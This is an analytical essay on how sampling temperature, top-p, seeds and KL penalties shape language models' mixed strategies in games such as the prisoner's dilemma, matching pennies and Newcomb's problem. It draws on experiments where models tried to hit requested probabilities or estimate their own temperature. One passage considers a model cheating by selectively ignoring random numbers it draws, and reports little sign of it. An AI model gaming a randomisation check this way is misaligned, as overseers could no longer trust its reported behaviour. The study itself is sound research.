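DeepSeek sampled at T = 1 in the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but recommends about 0.6 for running the finished model. Researchers often make a similar change between training and testing. *DeepSearch* (2025) trained at T = 1 with no cut-offs and tested at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. *Start Classifying* (2026) used T = 1 to train a model to use search and greedy decoding to test it. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) kept the temperature at 1 but lowered top-p from 0.95 to 0.7 to make test results less variable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used T = 0.6 for both the second stage of training and the evaluation.

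The last column below is calculated for a one-token choice. It gives the later cooperation rate of a model that cooperated 75% of the time under its training settings.

| Work | Training | Later use | 75% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | T = 1 | T ≈ 0.6 (recommended) | 86.2% |
| *DeepSearch* | T = 1, no cut-off | T = 0.6, top-p = 0.95 (testing) | 86.2% |
| *Start Classifying* (search task) | T = 1 | Greedy decoding (testing) | 100% |
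| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | T = 1, top-p = 0.95 | T = 1, top-p = 0.7 (testing) | 100% |
| *Beyond Accuracy* (second stage) | T = 0.6 | T = 0.6 (testing) | 75% |

Training at a higher temperature gives the model more varied answers to learn from. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for training on programming problems. The lower temperatures kept the model's randomness steadier but led to worse code reasoning, while high temperatures could make training unstable. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* compared five fixed temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 and found that the choice changed how the trained model traded accuracy against coverage, which is roughly the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. So the training temperature can have a lasting effect on the weights, even if an operator later samples at another temperature.

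*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) goes further and learns the temperature during training, favouring temperatures at which high-reward answers are more likely. Rewards shape this temperature as they shape the weights, which is a better reason to count it as part of the learned policy than an operator's preference would be.

### How much of the forecast survives?

Developers often penalise a model for moving away from a starting or reference model during reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, training maximises

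$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting model's distribution and β is the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^{R(y)/β}. For two actions with rewards R_C and R_D, the log-odds of cooperating are then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{R_C-R_D}{\beta}$$

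If the starting model is a pure predictor, the first term on the right is its forecast and the second is what the reward adds. This is the softmax rule from the control-cost models, except that the penalty is for departing from the forecast instead of from equal odds.

Suppose the starting model cooperates 70% of the time but defecting earns one point more. The best policy cooperates 46.2% of the time with β = 1, 24.0% of the time with β = 0.5, and only about once in 9,400 runs with β = 0.1. If the two actions earn the same reward, the best policy still cooperates 70% of the time, whatever β is.

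DeepSeek used β = 0.001 in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage. At that strength, a one-point difference in reward would change the optimal log-odds by 1,000, leaving no visible trace of the forecast. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so more of the forecast may survive than the formula implies. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model could change more than how far. *Beyond Accuracy* raised β from 0.001 to 0.01 in its second stage to keep the model closer to its earlier state, while Wang and colleagues used no such penalty.

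*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives evidence that much of the starting distribution remains useful. It tests a hybrid that samples from the base model where the base model and the reinforcement-trained model agree, and takes the trained model's most likely token where they disagree. On 120 competition mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid's success rate was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone at the best of three temperatures. The result may not carry over to most games, which have no answer key, but it is consistent with reinforcement learning changing some important choices and leaving much of the forecast alone.

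A 70% cooperation rate in a trained model could therefore be a forecast left over from pretraining, the result of stopping training before the rate reached 100%, or a mix that the reward favoured, and the scores would look the same in all three cases.

### Which methods learn to allow for the sampler?

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what agents learn when something changes their actions before they take effect. It distinguishes the virtual policy, the probabilities the agent specifies, from the empirical policy, the probabilities of the actions that occur. Exploration noise is one of the paper's examples of a modification. For a language model in training, the raw distribution would be the virtual policy and the distribution it samples from would be the empirical policy.

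They find that different methods respond differently:

- Methods that directly maximise total reward, such as evolution strategies, fully account for the modification.
- Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the best available action will follow. It ignores the modification.
- Sarsa estimates values from the next action instead of the best one. If it draws that action from the virtual policy, it too ignores the modification. If it uses the action that actually occurred, it allows for modifications at later steps but not at the current one.

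Suppose a model can give a short answer worth 6 points or attempt a ten-step argument worth 10. High-temperature sampling spoils each step 10% of the time, and one spoiled step makes the whole argument worth nothing, so the long argument earns about 3.5 points on average. A reward maximiser would learn to give the short answer, and so would the version of Sarsa that uses the actions that occurred. Q-learning would keep attempting the long argument because it ignores the chance that sampling will spoil later steps.

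A reward maximiser could also counteract the temperature by widening the gaps between scores. To choose an action 99% of the time at T = 2, a model needs a raw probability of 99.99%. Training at a high temperature may therefore produce a model whose probabilities are unusually concentrated at T = 1.

Langlois and Everitt don't analyse policy-gradient methods. If the updating program uses the same distribution as the sampler, the formula for J suggests that these methods belong with the reward maximisers, because the expected reward already includes the sampler's effects. If the two distributions differ, the methods don't fit neatly into either category.

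### Rewards that depend on the policy

Copies complicate training because changing one copy's policy changes the other's too. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend on both the action an agent takes and the distribution it draws that action from.

Their first example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box alone. The opaque box contains 10 points with the same probability that the agent takes only that box, and the transparent box always contains 5. An agent that always takes only the opaque box earns 10 points, while an agent that always takes both earns 5. Yet under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 points more than taking only the opaque one.

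Bell and colleagues prove that an agent that learns the values of actions, and increasingly takes the highest-valued one, can only settle on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose every action is among the best available given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is the only such policy here. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium if both players follow it. Copies of a value-learning agent in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore settle only on defection, although each would earn a point if they always cooperated.

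The result is better for the two taxis, whose game has the same structure as Death in Damascus, another of their examples. An even split is both the best shared policy and the only ratifiable one. But an agent that takes its top action except for a small, shrinking rate of random exploration never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on that policy. In a related, uneven example, softmax agents reliably reached the right mix if their temperature fell slowly enough.

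Bell and colleagues count exploration noise as part of the policy. Their definition of a softmax agent's policy includes the temperature, and their definition for the other kind of agent includes random exploration. If noise makes an agent take both boxes 10% of the time, the predictor responds to that 10%. Langlois and Everitt can treat the same noise as a modification outside the virtual policy. The two approaches suit different questions, since a predictor or opponent reacts to what an agent is likely to do, while a designer may want to know what the agent would do without the noise.

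Their convergence results assume value-learning methods and, in most cases, a temperature that falls towards zero. They leave policy-gradient methods to later work, but a short calculation shows why those methods could teach copies either to cooperate or to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising one copy's cooperation rate lowers its score by 1 point per unit of probability, while the matching rise in the other copy's rate raises it by 2. If the training software credits each copy's answer only with that copy's points, only the loss counts, and training pushes towards defection. Training pushes towards cooperation if the software also credits the answer with what the other copy gains. Such training could also affect which decision theory a model favours.

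### The distribution that training optimised

This suggests another candidate for a model's own policy, the distribution that reinforcement learning optimised, including the training temperature and cut-offs, though none of these works proposes it as a general definition. Suppose a developer trained a model at T = 0.6, and it cooperates 75% of the time at that temperature. If a single token determines the choice, the model's raw cooperation rate is 65.9%, and its rate is 69.5% when an operator runs it at T = 0.8. Under this criterion, the model's policy is to cooperate 75% of the time, even when it is deployed at T = 0.8.

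The criterion avoids the scaling problem, because rescaling the scores and the training temperature together leaves the optimised distribution unchanged. It also fits the view of Kenton and colleagues that much of a trained system's agency comes from the training process, because it identifies the distribution that would have been different if the rewards had been different. And it explains why an unannounced change of temperature can seem like interference with the model even when T = 1 has no special status.

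A base model has a forecast but no policy under this criterion, because its training never rewarded an action for its consequences. The policy for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning is the distribution at T = 1, so running the finished model at 0.6 makes its choices less random than that stage did. The criterion is harder to apply when a developer uses several stages with different settings or, as in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, changes the temperature during training. With sampler mismatch, the training may not optimise any single distribution.

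Developers of closed models rarely publish their training settings, so an outsider who knows that a provider has locked its sampler at T = 1 can't tell whether the developer trained the model with the same settings.

The more serious difficulty is that training optimises a model's behaviour only on the tasks it includes. A model trained on mathematics and programming problems may never have been rewarded for its choice in a prisoner's dilemma. If it cooperates 70% of the time there, the criterion can identify the temperature at which the model was trained, but it can't show that any reward favoured the 70%. That rate could come partly from the original forecast and partly from a side effect of rewards for something else.

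## Can a model control the mix it is deployed with?

A model might decide how often to cooperate when it makes the choice, even if training never settled this. It would have to pick target probabilities and then produce raw probabilities that the sampler converts into them. The arithmetic is simple for a one-token choice. But models tested in 2026 mostly failed to produce requested probabilities, even at T = 1, where the sampler leaves the raw probabilities unchanged. They did much better when an outside tool supplied a random number.

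### The raw odds a model would need

Because the sampler divides log-odds by T, a model has to start with log-odds T times the ones it wants. With q for the intended probability and r for the raw one:

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=T\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=\frac{q^{T}}{q^{T}+(1-q)^{T}}$$

If a copy's target probability of sending a telegram in the Platonia dilemma is 1/20, its target log-odds are ln(1/19), or −2.944. At T = 0.5, its raw log-odds must be half that, −1.472, which gives the raw rate of 18.7% mentioned earlier. The table extends this calculation to other targets and temperatures.

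| Intended probability | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 43.2% | 36.6% | 25% | 10% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 18.7% | 5% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 24.1% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.01% |

At low temperatures, the required raw probabilities cluster near 50%, so small errors in them have large effects. To send 5% of the time at T = 0.1, a copy needs a raw probability of 42.7%. If it produces 45% instead, it sends 11.9% of the time.

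At T = 0 the formula gives raw log-odds of zero for every target, whether 5% or 25%, and greedy decoding produces a pure strategy anyway.

A model also can't compensate for a temperature it doesn't know. Suppose all twenty copies run at the same temperature, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The best single raw rate for sending a telegram is about 15%. Exactly one copy then sends a telegram in 23.7% of games, compared with 37.7% if the copies know the temperature.

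A cut-off can make some probabilities unreachable even when the model knows every setting. If the sampler applies top-p = 0.9 after temperature, it removes "Send" whenever the tempered probability is 10% or less. The copy can raise its raw probability of "Send" enough to avoid this, but then it sends more than 10% of the time. It can get 0%, 100% or anything between 10% and 90%, but not 5%. If the sampler applied the cut-off first, compensating for T = 0.5 would work, because the raw 18.7% passes the cut-off and the temperature then lowers it to 5%.

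A model that writes before it answers can also use coin tosses, because an even split between heads and tails stays even at any positive temperature and any top-p above one half. To send the telegram with probability exactly 1/20 without knowing the settings, the model could write out five fair tosses, which have 32 equally likely results, and number 20 of those results. It would send the telegram on number 1, hold back on numbers 2 to 20, and repeat the five tosses after any of the other 12 results. This works only if the raw odds of each toss are even, whatever the earlier tosses were.

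### Can models produce odds on request?

Foster's study, a single-author preprint from November 2026, tests this directly. In one task, with no opponent or prize, the prompt asks the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time. The task uses nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100, and twelve versions of each prompt vary the letters and their order.

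The experiment used six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have public weights, while Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are available only through their developers' interfaces. The public-weight models answered each version 40 times and the others 10 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The public-weight models ran with no cut-offs, so sampling at T = 1 did not change their probabilities and left them nothing to compensate for.

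Qwen3.8 came closest to the requested probabilities when it answered without reasoning. Averaged over the two listing orders, it chose the named letter 11.9% of the time when the target was 10%, 30.8% when it was a third, and 89.4% when it was 90%. So its raw distribution did respond to the request, but it also chose the letter 18.3% of the time when the target was 1%, and 88.6% when it was two thirds. Its average error over the nine targets was 9.1 percentage points.

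The other two public models did worse. When the stated odds were uneven, Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 immediate answers, across six temperatures. Nemotron favoured whichever letter the prompt named, choosing it 56% of the time even when its stated probability was 1%.

Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error to 18.4 points. With reasoning and uneven odds, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Always picking the likelier letter gives an average error of at least 15.4 points over these targets, which accounts for most of the six models' errors of 15.5 to 18.7 points.

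The written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. A keyword search found phrases about being unable to randomize in 88% of Nemotron's replies and 68% of Qwen3.8's, although the sampler was drawing every token at random. Many replies also narrated an imaginary draw, such as a coin landing on one side. The search found such a draw in 64.5% of Gemma 4's replies. Fair draws would have led Gemma 4 to the less likely letter about 666 times in 3,840, and it never chose that letter. (A keyword shows only that a reply mentions an idea, as Foster warns, and the search of the commercial models' replies covered summaries of their reasoning.)

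In another experiment relevant to the coin-toss method, each model made ten decisions in a row while seeing a list of its earlier choices. When the prompt asked for even odds, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent fair tosses would do that in only about 12. When the stated probability was one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, as if it were matching a target count.

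A model that always alternated heads and tails when writing out coin tosses would not get independent results. The two-toss correction for a bent coin, which discards matching pairs and otherwise uses the first toss, wouldn't help. Alternating tosses never match, so the first toss would determine the outcome.

### Choosing the odds in a game

In the prescribed-odds task the prompt supplies the mix. A game requires the model to work out the mix as well. In Foster's variant of matching pennies, one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. In one version the prizes are as follows, with Row's first:

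| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $400, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

As with the guard and the officer, each player's equilibrium odds must leave the other indifferent, so Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. If Row's large prize rises from $400 to $800, Row should still play Top half the time, but Column should play Left only an eighth of the time. A Row player who follows its own prizes will instead play Top more often.

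All six models did that when they reasoned. When the large prize was eight times the base prize, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In the original experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people chose Top. As Column, Haiku chose Left 19.4% of the time in one version and 16.7% in the other, fairly close to the equilibrium rates of 25% and 12.5%, but Gemini never chose Left in either version.

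Foster read 68 replies in full. The equilibrium was worked out correctly in all 28 from Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 and in 17 of the 20 from Haiku, but every one of these replies then gave reasons for choosing a single action. In some replies as Column, the model chose Right because it had the larger share of the equilibrium mix, which turns a 75% chance into certainty. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

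That reply isn't clearly irrational, since picking one action doesn't lower the model's expected payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix. But an opponent who can study many runs of the same model can exploit it. An opponent that learned from half of the replies and played against the other half earned 16% to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model.

Overall frequencies can hide this predictability. When the large prize is twice the base prize, the game is symmetric and both players should mix evenly. Gemma 4 chose Top almost exactly half the time as Row, but only because it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies and the experimenter's shuffling put Top first in half the prompts.

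Gemini's results are harder to interpret because it had apparently seen the published experiment. In one version of the game, 42% of its replies as Row mentioned Goeree or Holt. Its reasoning was also inconsistent between roles. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, yet as Column it played Right every time. Gemini as Row would therefore usually mispredict Gemini as Column, though the prompt described the opponent only as "another participant".

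### What a higher temperature adds

Foster tested several temperatures, from 0.25 upwards, only on the public models answering without reasoning. Foster kept a temperature if at least 95% of a first batch of replies were valid, so the highest temperature kept was 1.25 for Qwen3.8, 1.5 for Gemma 4 and 1 for Nemotron. In the one trial at temperature 2, 13% of Gemma 4's replies in the game were invalid.

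The table covers 216 versions of the game prompt per model. A version counts as near-pure if the model chose the same action in at least 95% of its replies to that version.

| Model | T | Average share of the rarer action | Near-pure versions | Left, where equilibrium is 12.5% | Error on prescribed odds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 0.25 | 9.3% | 122 | 57.2% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | 1 | 28.9% | 7 | 52.4% | 9.1 |
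| Qwen3.8 | 1.25 | 31.4% | 2 | 54.2% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.25 | 1.5% | 201 | 28.1% | 18.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 1 | 4.5% | 176 | 28.5% | 18.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.5 | 6.9% | 152 | 31.7% | 18.0 |
| Nemotron | 0.25 | 18.4% | 75 | 59.2% | 36.7 |
| Nemotron | 1 | 36.1% | 0 | 53.7% | 29.8 |

Raising the temperature made all three models less predictable, but it didn't bring them to equilibrium. Gemma 4's rate of playing Left rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the target of 12.5%. A higher temperature only moves the choice probabilities for each prompt towards one half, which helps when the target lies in that direction.

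Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 removed 115 of Qwen3.8's near-pure versions but only 25 of Gemma 4's, presumably because the gaps between Gemma 4's scores are larger. An operator who picks T = 1 to make an agent unpredictable would therefore get very different results from the two models.

The log-odds rule applies to each prompt separately, so it can't predict these averages. Applied to Qwen3.8's average of 28.9% at T = 1, it would give 2.7% at T = 0.25. The measured figure is 9.3%, because prompts with nearly even odds lose much less of their variety than the rest.

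The experiment doesn't show whether a model would compensate for temperature if it could. The prompts never stated the temperature, and the scores for a one-letter answer are the same at every temperature. A direct test would state in the prompt that T = 0.5, ask the model to pick an option 1 time in 20, and check whether that option's raw probability rises to 18.7%. Gemma 4 would probably fail, since its probabilities didn't follow uneven odds even at T = 1.

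### Which distribution do experimenters measure?

The public-model figures at T = 1 describe both the raw and the deployed distribution. Earlier experiments on models playing games used different methods, and their results aren't directly comparable. The models they tested are now old, so their methods matter more here than their findings.

Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B on the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game called the stag hunt. They wanted the models' "underlying behaviour", independent of random sampling, so they analysed only the most likely token. With this method, temperature can't affect the result for a one-token choice, but a 51% leaning and a 99% leaning count as the same pure choice. Twenty copies that each had the ideal 5% chance of sending a telegram would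 be recorded as never sending one.

Ignoring the random draw didn't reveal a stable preference either. When GPT-3.5 answered without reasoning, it always chose option B if the prompt listed B first, and chose option A about two thirds of the time if the prompt listed A first. For answers that followed reasoning, Herr and colleagues had to consider temperature again, because sampling affects the reasoning on which the final token depends. They used temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

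In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) counted the moves Mixtral 8x7B sampled at T = 0.1 in 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of up to 50 rounds. The opponent defected at random with a set probability. Against an opponent that never defected, Mixtral defected more than 60% of the time in some cases and almost never in others. Chojnacki concludes that even a small positive temperature can drastically change an agent's strategy.

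A temperature of 0.1 removes most of the randomness from a choice with a raw split of 60 to 40, which becomes 98 to 2. But a split of 52 to 48 becomes only 69 to 31, so a near-tie can still go either way. In a repeated game, the model reads the history of earlier moves before making the next one. One near-tie in an early round could therefore send two games down different paths, even with little randomness in later rounds.

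In a later experiment with smaller models, Chojnacki read the next-token probabilities of "green" (cooperate) and "blue" (defect) instead of counting moves. The two methods give different numbers for the same model. A model with a 55% probability of "blue" at T = 1 would defect in 88% of moves sampled at T = 0.1.

### Can a model work out its own temperature?

A model has no direct access to its temperature, but the setting affects the text it writes, and that text becomes part of its input as it continues. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, used this as a minimal example of introspection. When they simply asked Gemini Pro 1.0, their main subject, to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one.

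Comșa and Shanahan then asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At T = 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At T = 1.5 it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Here the temperature affected the answer through the sentence. They offer the replies as illustrations and did not measure accuracy, but they note that the model's judgement was sometimes wrong.

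Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could make the same inference from the same sentence. In their analogy, someone takes a sleeper's temperature and shows the sleeper the thermometer when the sleeper wakes. The sleeper can then report a fever correctly, but not by introspection. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

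They ran two studies on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first repeated the elephant test at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, with three runs of each prompt. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their reports depended on the style of the sentence, which the prompt largely determined.

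The second study used sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. Each model judged the temperature of sentences it had just written, of its own sentences shown in a new prompt, and of sentences by the other models. Accuracy was no better than chance, and the models judged their own sentences no more accurately than one another's.

A model doesn't need privileged access to its temperature to control its mix, only an accurate estimate from some source. The more damaging result here is therefore that accuracy was at chance, though the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and a single short sentence gives little evidence of the temperature. A longer text could give more. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two words and knows that their raw odds are 70 to 30. The likelier word appears 70% of the time at T = 1 and 84.5% at T = 0.5. About 90 such choices would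 be enough to tell the two temperatures apart with a 5% chance of error.

That method requires the model to know its own raw odds. Comșa and Shanahan describe work by Binder and colleagues (2024) in which models, after extra training, predicted their own behaviour better than they predicted that of other models. The advantage was small and held only for short tasks. The method also needs text to work with, so it can't help a model whose whole answer is one letter.

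Telling the model its temperature would be far simpler. An operator can put the temperature in the prompt, and a developer that fixes the sampler, as Anthropic does for its newer models, can state the settings in the model's instructions. The model would still have the harder problem of producing the right raw odds.

### Does a random-number tool make the mix the model's own?

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated the decision to randomize from the task of generating randomness. In its game, two players each have seven horses of different speeds. Each player races one unused horse per round, and the faster horse earns a point. Choosing uniformly at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each move, the system privately offered the model a horse picked this way, and the model could race it or choose another.

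Yang disregarded any randomness from the sampler, which the paper calls "uncontrollable and biased noise", and measured how often models took the suggestion. When seven horses remain, taking the suggested one counts as 4.6 to 1 evidence that the model is randomizing on purpose, and refusing it counts as 2.5 to 1 evidence against. Two weaker models from early 2025 mostly ignored the suggestions. Three stronger ones often followed them when the prompt said that uniform random play was an equilibrium, but tended to stop when facing a weaker opponent with predictable habits. The evidence is thin because there were only ten tournaments for each pair of models.

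Yang's models could only accept or reject a random choice that had already been made. With Foster's tool, the model can set the odds itself. It decides whether to request a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and how to use it. To act with a 1-in-20 chance, for example, it can act only if the number is below 0.05. The table shows results for models that reasoned, with each pair of figures giving the result without the tool and then with it.

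| Model | Error on prescribed odds (points) | Error in the game (points) | Used the tool in the game* | Two copies agree as Row** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 99% | 90% → 52% |
| Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 85% | 95% → 52% |
| Gemini | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 62% | 98% → 66% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 7% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 62% | 99% → 61% |
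| Nemotron | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 94% | 94% → 50% |

*When the large prize was four or eight times the base prize. **When it was eight times the base prize; equilibrium is 50%.

When the odds are prescribed, the remaining errors are about as large as chance alone would produce. The tool also made copies far less alike in the game, except for Gemma 4, which rarely used it.

The tool should work at almost any temperature, although these runs all used T = 1 or the provider's default. Once the number 0.03 is in the text and the model is following a rule to act on anything below 0.05, the rare action becomes the likely next token. Low temperature then makes it even more likely, and top-p keeps it. The 1-in-20 odds come from the number and the threshold, so the model doesn't need to compensate for the sampling settings.

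Whether the resulting mix is the model's own depends on where the threshold came from. In the prescribed-odds task, the prompt set the threshold and the model only carried it out. In the game, the model had to choose it. As Row, Haiku played Top 49.7% and 55.0% of the time, and as Column it lowered its rate of Left from 28.3% to 10.6% when Row's prize doubled. There is a good case that this mix was Haiku's own by the earlier tests of responsiveness, control and knowledge, because the odds changed for the right strategic reason, Haiku could have changed or ignored them, and it had to have some threshold in mind to use the number at all.

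Gemma 4 used the tool to draw a number in 98% of decisions in the symmetric game, but in only 7% once the large prize grew, when it almost always played Top as Row. This near-pure play looks more like a choice because the tool was available. Without the tool, one could say that Gemma 4 would have mixed if it could.

A model could still cheat by selectively ignoring the numbers it draws, which is Hofstadter's worry about a player who won't abide by the die, but there is little sign of this. The models could draw up to four times per decision, but only Qwen3.8 and Nemotron ever drew more than once, in 30 and 17 decisions respectively. On the prescribed odds, nearly every choice fitted a simple threshold rule. This is not evidence against cheating when the stated odds are even, because a model could then choose between "below one half" and "above one half" after seeing the number. At uneven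 odds, Gemma 4 departed from the usual rule in only 31 of 3,840 decisions, and in those it used a reversed rule with the same probability.

The operator keeps some influence, because the same weights with the same prizes mix or don't mix depending on whether the operator provides the tool. The model may also take the paragraph offering the tool as a sign that randomizing is appropriate, and Foster notes that the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the number. But unlike temperature, the tool doesn't alter the odds a model has chosen.

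Temperature can still affect the decision to use the tool. As Row with the largest prize, Gemini drew a number in 38% of decisions. Without the tool, it had played Top 98.9% of the time. If it kept to that rate when it didn't draw, and played Top half the time when it did, it would play Top 80% of the time overall, close to the measured 78%. So Gemini's mix seems to combine a deliberate 50–50 gamble with a sampled decision about whether to gamble.

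## Does a model with a fixed seed or zero temperature mix at all?

If the seed, prompt and computation are fixed, a sampled model returns the same answer every time, as it does under greedy decoding. Anyone who can rerun the computation can learn the answer in advance, so to them the model has a definite action rather than a mixed strategy. For everyone else, the odds are the same as before the operator fixed the seed. Whether the model mixes therefore seems to depend on whose information counts, a question that also arises in work on predictors by philosophers and game theorists.

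### What the seed decides

Take a one-token choice in which "Cooperate" has a raw probability of 70%. The sampler picks it whenever the number that the seed produces is below the deployed probability, so the action depends only on that number and the temperature:

| Number the seed produces | T = 2 (60.4%) | T = 1 (70%) | T = 0.5 (84.5%) | T = 0 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
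| 0.72 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.90 | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

An operator who sets the temperature decides what share of seeds lead to cooperation. The seed then determines whether the model cooperates in a particular run, and fixing it doesn't change the probabilities.

An operator can therefore use the seed to choose the action. One who wants this model to defect at T = 1 can try seeds until one works, which takes 3.3 attempts on average, or about 100 if the model defects only 1% of the time. The search doesn't change the model's scores or reported probabilities for that choice. An operator who enters 42 without testing it also fixes the draw, but doesn't know what it will be.

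A fixed seed also makes sampling much like greedy decoding. The seed that produces 0.72 makes the model cooperate on every prompt where its deployed probability of cooperating is above 72%, and defect on the rest. Greedy decoding does the same with a threshold of 50%.

### Random to whom?

A seeded model can arguably still mix, because a draw is random for any party who can't predict it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe an agent who decides between two cities with a mental coin that she expects to land heads 50.05% of the time. They call the coin pseudo-random because she can find no pattern in it beyond its bias. A character called Death knows how the coin will land, so for Death the toss is a single definite action, even though it is a nearly even mix for her.

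A language model can't predict which answer a fixed seed will produce, because the scores for its first token are the same for every seed. If those scores give "Cooperate" a 70% probability, even a model with an exact estimate of its own odds could only forecast that it is 70% likely to answer "Cooperate". Putting the seed in the prompt wouldn't help unless the model could carry out the random number generator's arithmetic in its reasoning.

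A copy of the model shares its weights and prompt, so it may be able to work out the odds of each answer, but it can't predict from them which random number the other run will get. If the operator gave both runs the same seed, though, the copy's own answer is a strong clue to the other run's answer.

An opponent usually knows less than a copy and has to estimate the odds from earlier games. But a reused seed can make the draw predictable even to an opponent who knows nothing about seeds. Suppose a model plays matching pennies with even odds, and the software restarts the random number generator from the same seed every round. The model then keeps repeating its first move, and an opponent who notices this wins every later round. Adding the history of play to the prompt won't help if the odds stay even, because the generator still produces the same number, which falls on the same side of one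 half.

An operator who knows the seed can run the model in advance and see what it does. From the operator's point of view, the model then has a pure strategy, though the opponent is still right to treat it as mixed.

This reply fits Aumann and Brandenburger's account, which treats a player's mixed strategy as the other players' beliefs about what that player will do. It is less convincing to anyone who thinks a mixed strategy should be a deliberate gamble, because an opponent's ignorance of the seed doesn't show that the model chose the odds.

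### Predictors and chance devices

The first published account of Newcomb's problem, the puzzle of the opaque and transparent boxes, dates from 1969. In a footnote about people who try to escape prediction, the rule is that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to randomise consciously, for example by flipping a coin or by letting the choice depend on whether the next object they happen to see is blue. A powerful predictor might well know the colour of that object, so the rule seems to penalise handing the decision to a device, whether or not the predictor could foresee the result.

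Some rule like this is necessary. In the earlier version, the opaque box can hold 10 points and the transparent one holds 5. If the predictor filled the opaque box whenever the chooser was more likely than not to take only that box, a chooser who did so 51% of the time would always find it full and would earn 12.45 points on average, compared with 10 for one who always took only the opaque box.

The word "consciously" makes the rule awkward to apply to a language model. The rule best fits a model that requests a random number and takes one box if the number is below 0.51. As written, it doesn't seem to cover a model that merely has 51–49 odds when someone else's sampler draws its answer, because that model hasn't decided to gamble. The seed makes no difference in either case.

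The philosopher Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) concerns a predictor who can foresee some draws but not others. Lu's undergraduate dissertation *On Dicing with Death*, which argues against Ahmed, describes the case. Death will be in either Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow, and you survive only if you are in the other city. He chose his city long ago by predicting where you would go, and he is very good at this. For a small fee, a merchant offers to settle your choice with a coin toss that even Death can't predict.

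Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee Δ, and let x be your probability that Death is in Damascus. CDT then gives these values:

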